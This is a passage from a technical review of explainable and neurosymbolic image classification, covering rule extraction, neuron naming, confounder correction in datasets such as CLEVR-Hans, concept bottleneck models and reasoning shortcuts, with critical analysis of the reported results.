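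The effect on the face network was large. Its F1 score on the test images was 0.669, about what a classifier would get by calling every picture a proper face, because half of them are. On the training images, the altered network must have missed most of the proper faces. Performance on teapots and tissue did not change, although the rules agreed with those networks as closely as with the face network. The rules' agreement with a network was therefore a poor guide to whether the network depended on the concepts in them.

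Finzel and colleagues say in their conclusion that switching off the rule concepts caused high drops in performance, but this is true only for the faces, not the other datasets. Even for the faces, they compared only the two stages. Switching off 44 other relevant filters might have reduced performance just as much, and a comparison with such a group would show whether the filters in the rules mattered more.

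The lack of a drop for teapots shows that the network could recognise these teapots without the filters in the rule. It doesn't prove that the network ignored the spout and handle, because several filters may carry the same information, so that the rest can supply it when some are off, as with the sensors of the OR alarm.

### Whether the network uses the relations

Switching off a filter removes a concept wherever it occurs in the image, so it can't show whether the network uses the relation between two concepts. A network that needed only a spout and a handle, in any arrangement, would also fail without them. Finzel and colleagues argue that their results support the importance of spatial arrangement, but in CoReX they change the relations only in the learned rules and leave the network unchanged.

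A network that distinguishes proper faces from jumbled ones must use position in some way, though not necessarily the relations in the rules, because both kinds of face contain the same parts. This argument doesn't apply to teapots, since a spout alone is good evidence that an object isn't a vase. The swaps in LIME-Aleph would test more directly whether a network uses the relations, but they are harder to do on photographs. Rabold and colleagues note that objects in real images have irregular outlines, so two regions may not fit in each other's place.

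An example from Finzel and colleagues shows why a test on the network is needed. In the dataset of women's and men's faces, one rule included a feature at the border of the image, which had nothing to do with the person. When the researchers told Aleph not to use that feature, it found new rules that covered every example the old ones had, except for one unusual image. Both sets of rules thus matched the network almost equally well, although only one referred to the border. If the network did respond to the border, the new rules would look more sensible but hide a fault that a developer would want to know about.

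A developer could also use disagreements between the rules and the network to choose which images to inspect, even if the rules are only an approximation. In one case, the network classified a teapot correctly but the rules did not, because the spout was not among the most relevant concepts in that image. In another, the network mistook a man for a woman, although none of the rules for women applied to his picture. Finzel and colleagues take this as a sign that the network reached its decision in an unusual way.

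### Naming hidden neurons with a class hierarchy

CoReX relies on people to name the concepts. A group that includes Pascal Hitzler at Kansas State University automates the naming with a method called concept induction. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, apply it to hidden neurons, the units between a network's input and its output. Their network classifies scenes and was trained on ADE20K, a collection of annotated photographs.

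The method starts with two sets of images, one that activates a neuron and one that doesn't. A reasoner then searches for a class that describes the first set but not the second. The reasoner uses a description logic, a logic for stating how classes relate to each other, and a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.

Suppose a neuron responds to pictures that contain a river, a lake or a fountain, but not to pictures of bedrooms and streets. None of those three labels covers all the pictures that activate it. If the hierarchy in the background knowledge lists all three as kinds of water feature, the reasoner can propose "water feature" as the neuron's name. Network Dissection, an earlier method, compares a neuron's activity with a fixed set of labels and doesn't reason about how the labels are related.

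The researchers treat the proposed name as a hypothesis and test it on new images. If the name is right, images of water features should usually activate the neuron. Dalal and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the neuron may also respond to many other things. For example, a neuron that responds to every outdoor scene would pass a test that used only pictures of water features. The test therefore also needs pictures without water features, to measure how often those activate the neuron.

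They use these results to give each name an error margin, which indicates how likely an image that activates the neuron is to contain the named concept. They check the margins using data from an experiment with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

This likelihood depends on both the neuron and how common the concept is. Suppose a neuron responds to 90% of images with water features and 30% of images without them. If half of all images contain a water feature, 75% of the images that activate the neuron contain one. If only one image in ten contains a water feature, the figure falls to 25%. An error margin measured on one collection of images could therefore be misleading for another, even if the neuron responds to each type of image at the same rate in both.

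### How the names compare with those from other methods

Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other ways of naming neurons. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to match neurons with common English words from a list. The other method uses GPT-4, a language model, instead of the reasoner to propose concepts. Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction is competitive with both, based on statistical tests of the neurons' responses and an analysis of how well the layer as a whole represents each concept.

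The reasoner did less well when people judged the names. Participants in a Mechanical Turk study found human-written explanations the most meaningful, and found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than the reasoner's. A large hierarchy allows precise names, but a class that separates two sets of images well may not be the word a person would choose.

Dalal and colleagues consider this a trade-off, because their reasoner is transparent while GPT-4 is a black box. Someone can check which classes the reasoner considered and why a name fits the two sets of images, which makes mistakes in the hierarchy or the image labels easier to find. But the reasoning explains only how the name was chosen, not how the network's weights make the neuron respond to those images. A name from GPT-4 that passed the same tests on new images would be just as well supported.

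### From what activates a neuron to what it does

Even an accurate name for a neuron may not explain the network's decisions, because the neuron could respond reliably to water while the later layers make little use of its signal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of research on networks' internal computations, makes this point about probes, which are simple classifiers that detect information in a network's hidden layers. Finding the information there doesn't show how the network uses it to produce an output.

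Sawant and Krejčí also describe a problem with giving each neuron a single name. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The same problem challenges CoReX's assumption that each filter stands for one concept. Dalal and colleagues accept that information is often spread across neurons, and that groups of neurons indicate something specific when they are active together. Their error margins measure how unreliable a single name is, but don't identify the other things the neuron responds to.

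As a remedy, Sawant and Krejčí describe changing the network's internal activity and observing the result. For the water neuron, a researcher could run the network on a picture of a dry park, replace the neuron's activity with its value from a picture of a lake, and see whether the scene prediction changes. If it moved towards "lake", that would be evidence that the neuron contributes to the decision in the way its name suggests. If nothing changed, the researcher would have to repeat the test on a group of neurons that respond to water, since changing only one may not be enough to alter the prediction.

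## Correcting image classifiers through heat maps and through symbols

LIME could reveal that the network relied on the snow behind the wolves because the snow and the animals occupy different parts of the photographs. A developer who sees such a heat map can try to correct the network by penalising it in further training for relying on the background. Researchers call a network with this fault a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. The misleading cue, called a confounder, accompanies a class in the training data but doesn't determine it.

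Some confounders occupy the same pixels as the object to be classified. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates this with handwritten digits. In the training set each digit has its own colour, but in the test set the colours no longer match the digits. A small network classified every training digit correctly but only 23% of the test digits. In one case it mistook a zero for a nine because the zero had the colour of the nines in the training set. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero, which was the right object, but did not show that its colour had caused the mistake.

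### The grey cube

Stammer and colleagues built CLEVR-Hans, a harder version of this problem, from computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The smaller of its two datasets, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes.

| Class | What every picture contains | Training and validation pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | The large cube has a random colour |
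| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | No confounder | No confounder |

Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test pictures. The larger dataset, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of which are confounded. Some of its rules concern the position or number of objects.

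One network might assign a picture to class 1 only if it contains a large cube, and another only if it contains a large grey object. Both could produce the same heat map for a training picture from class 1, highlighting the cube. The user also can't correct the second network by marking the cube's pixels as relevant or irrelevant, because the grey colour and the shape are in the same pixels.

### Explaining and correcting a table of objects

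Stammer and colleagues propose a model that turns an image into a table before classifying it. The first part, built around the Slot Attention module, separates the scene into objects and fills in a row for each, with columns for shape, size, colour, material and position. The second part, a Set Transformer, predicts the class from the rows, regardless of their order.

To explain a decision, Stammer and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the table instead of the pixels. Each cell gets a score, so a user can see that "grey" in the cube's row counted heavily towards class 1. This is a feature attribution whose features are symbols. They call the model neurosymbolic, but the part that chooses the class is a neural network and applies no explicit rules. Its explanation is therefore no more guaranteed to be faithful than any other attribution.

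The user corrects the model by marking the cells that ought to matter. Training then minimises

L = L_class + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_d (A_id − e_id)²,

where L_class is the ordinary classification error, i runs over the N training pictures and d over the cells of the table. A_id is 1 if the user marked the cell and 0 otherwise, e_id is the score that the explanation gives the cell, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a picture in class 1, the user marks "large" and "cube" in one row and "large" and "cylinder" in another. A high score for "grey" then adds to the loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower it.

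For comparison, Stammer and colleagues corrected an ordinary image network with the same kind of penalty, using its Grad-CAM maps as the explanations and outlines of the relevant objects as the marks. In both cases they simulated a user who always gave complete and correct feedback. The table below shows average accuracy over five training runs. "Confounded" refers to the validation pictures, in which the large cube is still grey, and "clean" refers to the test pictures.

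| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, confounded | CLEVR-Hans3, clean | CLEVR-Hans7, confounded | CLEVR-Hans7, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network, corrected by heat map | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Table-based model | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Table-based model, corrected by symbol | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

On CLEVR-Hans3, the heat map correction moved the maps onto the right objects but raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, while the symbolic correction raised it by 9.6 points. Stammer and colleagues conclude that heat map correction fails on CLEVR-Hans, but their results for the larger dataset don't support this. On that dataset, the heat map correction raised clean accuracy by 4.8 points and the symbolic correction by 4.0, although the symbolic correction removed a larger share of the remaining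 errors (44% against 31%).

The two corrections also started from different models. Stammer and colleagues had already trained the first part of the table-based model to recognise colours, shapes and materials in the original CLEVR pictures, which lack these confounders. This training may explain much of that model's 11-point lead on CLEVR-Hans3 before any correction. They didn't try a heat map correction on the table-based model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the model.

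The clean test is still good evidence that the symbolic correction changed what the model relies on. The test pictures break the link between the class and the grey cube, so a model that still relied on the grey would get many of them wrong. The explanations also moved 73% closer to the true rules on CLEVR-Hans3, but this is weaker evidence because the penalty trained the model to produce those scores. When Stammer and colleagues gave the second part a correct table instead of a detected one, the corrected model was almost perfect on the test pictures, so most of its remaining errors must have come from misread objects.

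On CLEVR-Hans7, the explanations improved least for two classes that involve counting, such as one with three spheres in the left half of the picture. The gap to the true rules shrank by 29% for these classes and by 62% to 73% for the other five. Stammer and colleagues suspect that the Set Transformer is bad at counting. The feedback may be another cause, since marking a sphere shows that it matters but not that there have to be three.

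### Telling the model only what to ignore

The simulated users knew the full rule for every class. Anyone with that knowledge could classify the tables with a few lines of code and wouldn't need to train the second part. In practice, a user is more likely to notice one wrong reason without knowing the full rule.

Stammer and colleagues tested this case with a single correction, that grey should never matter. The penalty squares the gradient of the model's output with respect to each "grey" cell and adds up the results over all objects and pictures. This one correction covers the whole training set, so the user doesn't have to inspect pictures one by one.

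Clean accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are of equal size, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen, from about 96% to about 83%. The size of this loss is uncertain because the results varied a lot between runs, but the correction seems to have replaced many of the old mistakes with new ones.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) states that methods that penalise wrong reasons do not necessarily teach a model the right ones, and recommends removing a known confounder from the training data instead. This is fairly easy when a table lists the objects in an image, because a program can change the colour in a cube's row without redrawing the picture.

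Both remedies require a column for the confounder. If all the pictures in class 1 had a slightly darker background, the user would have no cell in the table to mark. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026) points out that research on concept-level correction, including later work by Stammer, typically assumes a largely fixed vocabulary. The correction also assumes that the "grey" column represents grey, which isn't certain when a network has learned to fill it in.

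### Comparing SHAP scores with an expert's knowledge

The researchers knew the right reasons in CLEVR-Hans because they had made the pictures, whereas *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) takes them from art historians. Its main dataset, MonuMAI, has 1,092 photographs of historic façades in four styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. Experts also marked 4,583 architectural elements of 14 types, such as horseshoe arches and broken pediments.

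The classifier uses a detector to find elements in the photograph and give each a confidence value. It then adds up these values for each of the 14 types of element, so a façade with two confidently detected horseshoe arches scores nearly 2 for horseshoe arches. A small neural network predicts the style from these totals.

The expert knowledge is a graph that links each element to the styles it is typical of. It links a horseshoe arch to Hispanic-Muslim, and a rounded arch to Renaissance and Baroque. In the calculations, a link counts as +1 and a missing link as −1.

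After training the classifier, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues compute SHAP scores for the 14 totals and turn them into a second graph, one for each photograph. The program links an element to a style in two cases:

- The detector found the element, and its SHAP score for the style is positive.
- The detector did not find the element, and its score is negative. Its absence counted against the style, so the classifier treats it as typical of that style.

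The measure of disagreement, SHAP GED, is essentially the number of links in this graph that the experts' graph lacks. In Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues' example photograph, the detector found a rounded arch and, with low confidence, a trefoil arch. The trefoil arch has a SHAP score of 0.04 for Renaissance, but the experts list it as Gothic, so this link is a mismatch. A missing broken pediment has a score of −0.16 for Baroque, which agrees with the experts. The other links agree too, so the photograph has one mismatch.

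### A penalty that works through the detector

During training, the size of a mismatch is

β = max(0, −K · S),

where K is +1 or −1 according to the experts' graph and S is the SHAP score of a detected element for the photograph's correct style. If the example photograph shows a Renaissance façade, K is −1 for the trefoil arch and β is 0.04. The program then multiplies the detector's error on that element by 1 + β, or in another version by e^β. It can also apply the largest multiplier in a photograph to every element in it.

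The penalty therefore gives more weight to some of the detector's errors but doesn't act on the classifier that chooses the style, although the classifier produced the mismatch. This could help if the trefoil arch was a false detection. If the arch is really there, however, the detector was right, and penalising its errors more heavily doesn't directly train the classifier to use the arch differently. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention the possibility of penalising the classifier but didn't try it.

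The method was tested on MonuMAI and PASCAL-Part, a set of everyday photographs labelled with parts such as wheels and legs. A lower SHAP GED means closer agreement with the graph.

| Training | MonuMAI accuracy | MonuMAI SHAP GED | PASCAL-Part accuracy | PASCAL-Part SHAP GED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 86.8% | 0.93 | 82.4% | 0.45 |
| 1 + β, each element | 86.3% | 0.69 | 79.7% | 0.65 |
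| e^β, each element | 88.6% | 1.16 | 81.0% | 0.55 |
| 1 + β, whole photograph | 87.2% | 0.55 | 80.3% | 0.42 |
| e^β, whole photograph | 88.6% | 1.09 | 82.7% | 0.56 |

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues recommend the version with 1 + β for the whole photograph, because it improved both agreement and accuracy on MonuMAI. But the MonuMAI test set has about 219 photographs, a fifth of the total, so the 0.4-point gain in accuracy amounts to one photograph. The two most accurate versions classify about four more photographs correctly than the unpenalised model, but they agree with the experts less than it does. On PASCAL-Part, the recommended version barely improved agreement and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

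Chance may account for much of the variation in agreement. The two multipliers are almost the same for small mismatches, at 1.16 and 1.17 when β is 0.16, the largest score in the example photograph. Such a small difference in training seems unlikely to halve the disagreement in one case and increase it in the other. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that e^β concentrates on extreme mismatches, which would matter only if many scores were much larger than those in the example. They give one result per setting, without the spread over repeated runs that could settle the question.

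### What agreement with the experts is worth

The experts' graph describes the styles incompletely. When Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues classified the façades by adding up the detected elements typical of each style, with no trained classifier, accuracy was only 54.8%. One likely reason is that Renaissance and Baroque share three types of element (rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes), which make up 43% of all the elements in the dataset. The trained classifier has to weigh the elements in ways that the graph doesn't specify. Some of its mismatches with the graph could be useful regularities that the experts left out.

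The same problem is more obvious in PASCAL-Part. Its graph gives cars and buses identical parts, and a sheep's leg has the same label as a person's. An ordinary image network without part detection reached 87.2% on this dataset, better than every part-based version, but only 84.9% on MonuMAI.

SHAP GED also counts only links, so a score of 0.001 can count as large a mismatch as a score of 0.5. It assumes that the scores reflect what the prediction depended on, but the examples from Létoffé and colleagues show that this can be false.

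A model that agrees with the graph will look right to an art historian, but testing whether it reasons better requires data in which the wrong reasons no longer lead to the right answer, as in the CLEVR-Hans test pictures. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues have no such test, since they split a single collection at random into training and test photographs. They could, for example, have trained the model on a selection in which nearly all the Gothic façades had a porthole, and tested it on Gothic façades without one. If the penalised model then did better than the unpenalised one, agreeing with the graph would have had a practical benefit.

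### Corrections tested on medical images

More recently, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on real images in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. A classifier has to tell primordial follicles from growing ones in microscope images of rat ovaries. The correct criterion is the arrangement of the cells around the egg, but growing follicles are usually also larger. Of the 1,507 images, 1,235 show either a small primordial follicle or a large growing one.

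A classifier that used only size would be right on 82% of these images. Bender and colleagues therefore measure accuracy separately for small primordial, large primordial, small growing and large growing follicles, and average the four results. The size-only classifier scores 50% on that measure.

They argue that attribution maps can miss a reliance on size, position or overall colour, and cannot highlight something that is absent. Size has the same problem as the grey of the cube, because a map of the whole follicle looks right either way. They use counterfactual images instead. A generative model alters an image slightly until the classifier changes its answer, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too:

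1. If the follicle has only become larger and the classifier now says "growing", the correct answer is still "primordial".
2. The program adds the altered image to the training data with the label "primordial".
3. After going through all the images, it retrains the classifier and can start again.

The expert doesn't need a word for the confounder, so the correction isn't limited to the fixed vocabulary of the CLEVR-Hans table. But the correction produces a set of new examples rather than a statement that anyone could read or reuse.

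A competing method, RR-ClArC, comes closer to the instruction to ignore grey. It works on an ordinary network, which has no table, so it first finds a direction in the network's internal activity that separates images with the confounder from images without it. It then adds the penalty

λ · (∇ₐf · v)²,

where a is the internal activity, f is the output (with an optional weight for each class) and v is the direction. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change along v, and training pushes that response towards zero. The direction takes the place of the "grey" column.

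The table shows average group accuracy for three of the datasets that Bender and colleagues tested. In the first, a network recognises blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the men are blond. In the second, Camelyon17, it detects cancer cells in tissue, and the confounder is the hospital that prepared the slide. DFR, a method that doesn't use explanations, retrains the last layer of the network on equal numbers of images from each group.

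| Method | Blond hair | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| DFR | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

All the corrections improved results on a measure where a model gains little from following the confounder. This is much better evidence than agreement with an expert's graph. The gains can be smaller when the starting model is better. On Camelyon17, for example, a classifier built on UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, improved from 70.6% to 75.2%.

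The comparison between the methods is less clear. DFR and RR-ClArC received perfect labels showing which images contained the confounder, while the counterfactual method received none. But in most of the experiments, its "expert" was another neural network, trained on data without the artificial confounder. A developer who had such a network could use it directly. Bender and colleagues tested feedback from a human expert only on artificial pictures of squares, where it also improved the classifier. Random feedback reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the extra images alone don't explain the gains.

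The method also depends heavily on the program that generates the images. Bender and colleagues tried three others on Camelyon17, and none improved the uncorrected classifier.

Judging thousands of altered images would take an expert a long time. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes sorting the changes into directions with distinct meanings, so that the expert makes one decision per direction instead of one per image. This restores the main advantage of the instruction to ignore grey, which applied to every image at once.

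### Labels and validation data

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods on artificial and real images. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the others, and counterfactual images improved performance most consistently. Both researchers had worked on the counterfactual method, so the result is not independent confirmation.

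Delzer and Bender's results also show that the other methods are hard to use without labels for the confounder. They tried to obtain the labels with SpRAy, which groups images by the similarity of their heat maps, but it worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. One reason may be that two networks can use different properties of an object and still have similar heat maps, as in the CLEVR-Hans example. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) labels affected images semi-automatically using concepts found inside the network, and reports finding and reducing the influence of confounders in four medical datasets.

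The settings for a correction are also hard to choose, because the validation images usually contain the same confounder as the training images. Bender and colleagues propose using the share of counterfactual images in which the expert agrees that the class has changed. Like SHAP GED, this measures agreement with an expert, but it is computed only over images that changed the classifier's answer, so the expert is judging something known to affect the classifier.

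The alternative is to rely on the few validation images that break the pattern. The follicle dataset has only 117 small growing follicles. If a developer set aside a tenth of them for validation, one image would change the accuracy for that group by about eight percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking of two methods.

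## Using attribution to check whether a system's concepts mean what their names say

The correction "ignore grey" in CLEVR-Hans relied on the column named "grey" recording grey. Every system that reasons from named concepts likewise relies on its names being accurate. The simplest such system is a concept bottleneck model, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes as f(g(x)). A network g turns an image x into a short list of concepts that people chose in advance, such as "bone spurs", and a second model f predicts the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from that list alone. Many neurosymbolic systems have the same structure, with logical rules in place of f.

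Such a system can print a trace from the concepts to the answer. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes these traces as faithful to the symbolic computation but not showing how the network produced its symbols. Attribution could help show this, because it can be applied to g one concept at a time to find the pixels that led it to output "bone spurs".

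### Looking for the wing

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tried this on two datasets. One has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The other has 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts that doctors use to grade arthritis. For the birds, they drew maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, using training photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg.

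This may be because the labels describe the species, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, even when the wing isn't visible. A network can therefore predict the wing pattern correctly by identifying the species from any part of the bird.

The maps alone are weak evidence for this. Margeloiu and colleagues show only a few examples, and they suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. Adebayo and colleagues found that integrated gradients can trace a bird's outline even when much of the network has random weights, so a map of the whole bird doesn't prove that the network used the whole bird.

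In their other experiment, which doesn't rely on maps, they trained models to grade knees from a single concept and compared the errors with those of an "oracle" given the concept's true value. In an independent model, g and f are trained separately, and f learns from true concept values. In a joint model, both are trained at once to minimise the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts.

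| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the joint model did much better than the oracle, so its concept value must have contained information about the grade that the true concept doesn't. The network can add this information because it outputs a decimal number. If the true values are 0, 1 and 2, an output of 1.3 instead of 1 can tell f more than the concept alone. A trace that cites the concept would then leave out part of what f used. Training the independent model doesn't reward g for adding such information, and that model's errors were close to the oracle's.

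### Playing cards and black patches

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found similar maps for birds, some of which centred on the eye when the concept had nothing to do with the eye. In a follow-up, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues blamed the labels. They made sets of 10,000 pictures, with three playing cards in each picture. Each concept is a card, and the labels list only the cards in the picture.

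When the combinations of cards varied, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card. A network trained without card labels had only 30% to 40% there, about what chance would give with three cards. Furby and colleagues then used only six fixed hands, so the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together. For most cards, the relevance fell in the wrong places, although the models identified 99.99% of the concepts correctly. If two cards always appear together, a network can use either to detect both. The relevance maps showed this fault, which can't be seen from the network's accuracy on similar pictures.

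The results for chest x-rays were less clear. Even for the best concepts, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the regions that radiologists had marked. Furby and colleagues drew these maps with Guided Grad-CAM, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation check, so the low share could be due to the networks or to the maps.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested concepts without using maps. They blacked out the part of the image that a concept describes and measured how much the concept's predicted value changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then did the same with an unrelated part.

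| Images | Change with the matching part hidden | Change with an unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Squares and triangles | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

The bird result supports Margeloiu and colleagues' conclusion without depending on a saliency method. In one photograph, hiding the tail did not change the predicted tail colour, presumably because the network could infer it from the head and body. Using the image's average colour instead of black for the masks gave similar results, so the black patches are unlikely to be the cause.

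For squares and triangles, masking suggests that the network uses the right part of the image. Yet when Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging pixel changes outside that part, they could move the concept's value across its whole scale. Ordinary pictures don't contain such changes, so the search shows what can influence the network, while masking shows what usually does. The two tests also conflict on concept embedding models, a newer design that represents each concept by a list of numbers. The search affected these models less, but hiding the wrong shape changed their predictions for squares and triangles almost as much (0.355) as hiding the right one (0.380).

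### A network that swaps 0 and 1

Concept bottleneck models usually learn from labels for every concept. Because labelling concepts is expensive, many neurosymbolic systems learn only from the final answers, and their designers expect the rules to force the network to learn the right concepts.

Suppose a system receives two handwritten digits, a and b, each either 0 or 1. A network reads the digits, and a rule outputs a XOR b, which is 1 if the digits differ. The training data contain the images and the correct outputs but not the digits. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the outputs right:

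| Digits in the images | Correct output | Network's readings | Rule's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

For the second pair, the printed proof would read "the first digit is 1, the second is 0, they differ, so the output is 1." The reasoning is valid and the output is correct, but both premises are false. More training images wouldn't help, since the table already covers every combination. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) reports that 11 of 20 training runs on this task learned the swap.

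Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut: the network fits the training outputs as well as possible, but its concepts don't match the true ones. They also show how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the network's readings and β the rule. Every mapping α with

β(α(g)) = β(g) for all g in the training data

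fits perfectly. One such mapping is the correct reading, and the others are shortcuts.

If the network reads each image separately and in the same way, it can keep the digits, swap them, always read 0 or always read 1. The last two make the rule output 0 every time, so only the correct reading and the swap fit. If the network reads both images together, it can read each of the four digit pairs as either of the two pairs that give the same output. That gives 2⁴ = 16 mappings that fit, of which 15 are shortcuts.

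A shortcut does no harm to someone who needs only the outputs, but it does when people read the explanation or use the concepts for something else. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a car that has to stop for red lights and pedestrians. If its network reports pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. But if a developer puts the same network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

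### How often it happens and what prevents it

In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested three neurosymbolic methods on XOR with three binary inputs and on adding two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination of inputs. They trained each method until they had 30 runs that fitted the data almost perfectly. Every run on XOR learned a shortcut, as did 83% to 100% of the runs on addition, depending on the method. No run learned a shortcut when the networks had to process each input separately.

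Separate reading works here because of the rules. With three inputs, swapping every 0 and 1 reverses the XOR output, so a network that reads all the inputs the same way can't use the swap. In the addition task, 0 + 0 = 0 forces the network to read 0 correctly, 0 + 1 = 1 then fixes the reading of 1, and so on up to 9. With four inputs, the swap leaves the XOR output unchanged, so the network can use it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports a concept accuracy of 50% for every model on that task, as expected if half the runs learned the swap.

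Addition also stops being safe if some sums are missing. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes a dataset with the digits 0 to 4 and only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the network reads 2 as d, it has to read 3 as 5 − d and 4 as 6 − d. Three values of d keep all the readings between 0 and 4:

- d = 2 gives the correct readings.
- d = 3 turns 2, 3 and 4 into 3, 2 and 3.
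- d = 4 turns them into 4, 1 and 2.

In principle, one labelled image of a 2 would rule out both shortcuts, but labels alone were not enough on a harder dataset that Marconato and colleagues also tested, which had 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The networks scored 85 to 99 out of 100 on the sums but almost zero on the digits, even though they read each image separately. Adding labels for some digits helped one of the three methods a little and the others not at all. Digit scores rose to 88 and 99 for two methods, but only to 42 for the third, when the researchers combined the labels with a penalty that encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often.

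Training on a second task can help more. On another small set of digit pairs, training on sums alone gave digit scores of about zero, while training on both sums and products gave at least 98 for all three methods. The sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers up to their order, so most wrong readings of the digits produce a wrong sum or product. But a developer has to find a second task that uses the same concepts.

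Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog, one of the three methods, on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. It scored 71.4 on the driving decisions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the decision score to 68.2. Training the concept network on the labels alone gave a concept score of only about 60, so shortcuts account for only part of the errors, and some of the labels were poor too.

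A developer can try to make the system report its uncertainty instead of preventing shortcuts. In the XOR task with two digits, the training data support the swap as well as the correct reading, so a well-calibrated system would give each reading a probability of 1/2. Many systems can't do this because they treat the two digits as independent. If each digit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output is also 0 or 1 with equal probability. Training penalises that, so the network does better by giving one reading a high probability. Averaging the predictions of networks from several runs restores the uncertainty. If the other nine runs in the 20-run experiment learned the correct reading, the average would give it a probability of about 45%.

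### What attribution can catch

If the correct network gives an image probability p of being a 1, the swapped network gives it 1 − p. At every pixel, the two networks' gradients have the same size and opposite signs, so a heat map that shows only size is identical for both. The signs also match if each map is computed for the digit its network predicts. The same holds for LIME and SHAP, because the networks differ only in the names of their outputs. A more faithful attribution method would therefore not expose the swap.

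A person who sees a 1 in the image and the reading "0" beside it will notice the mismatch at once, but only by labelling the concept themselves, without any help from the heat map.

Attribution is more useful when a network reads a concept from the wrong place. If the map for "red light" highlights a pedestrian, engineers have good reason to distrust the name. Maps could also expose a network that reads two digits together and reports 3 and 5 as 4 and 4, which gives the correct sum from the wrong digits. To keep its sums right across different pairs, the network's reading of the first digit would have to depend on the second image, and a map for the first digit could show that dependence.

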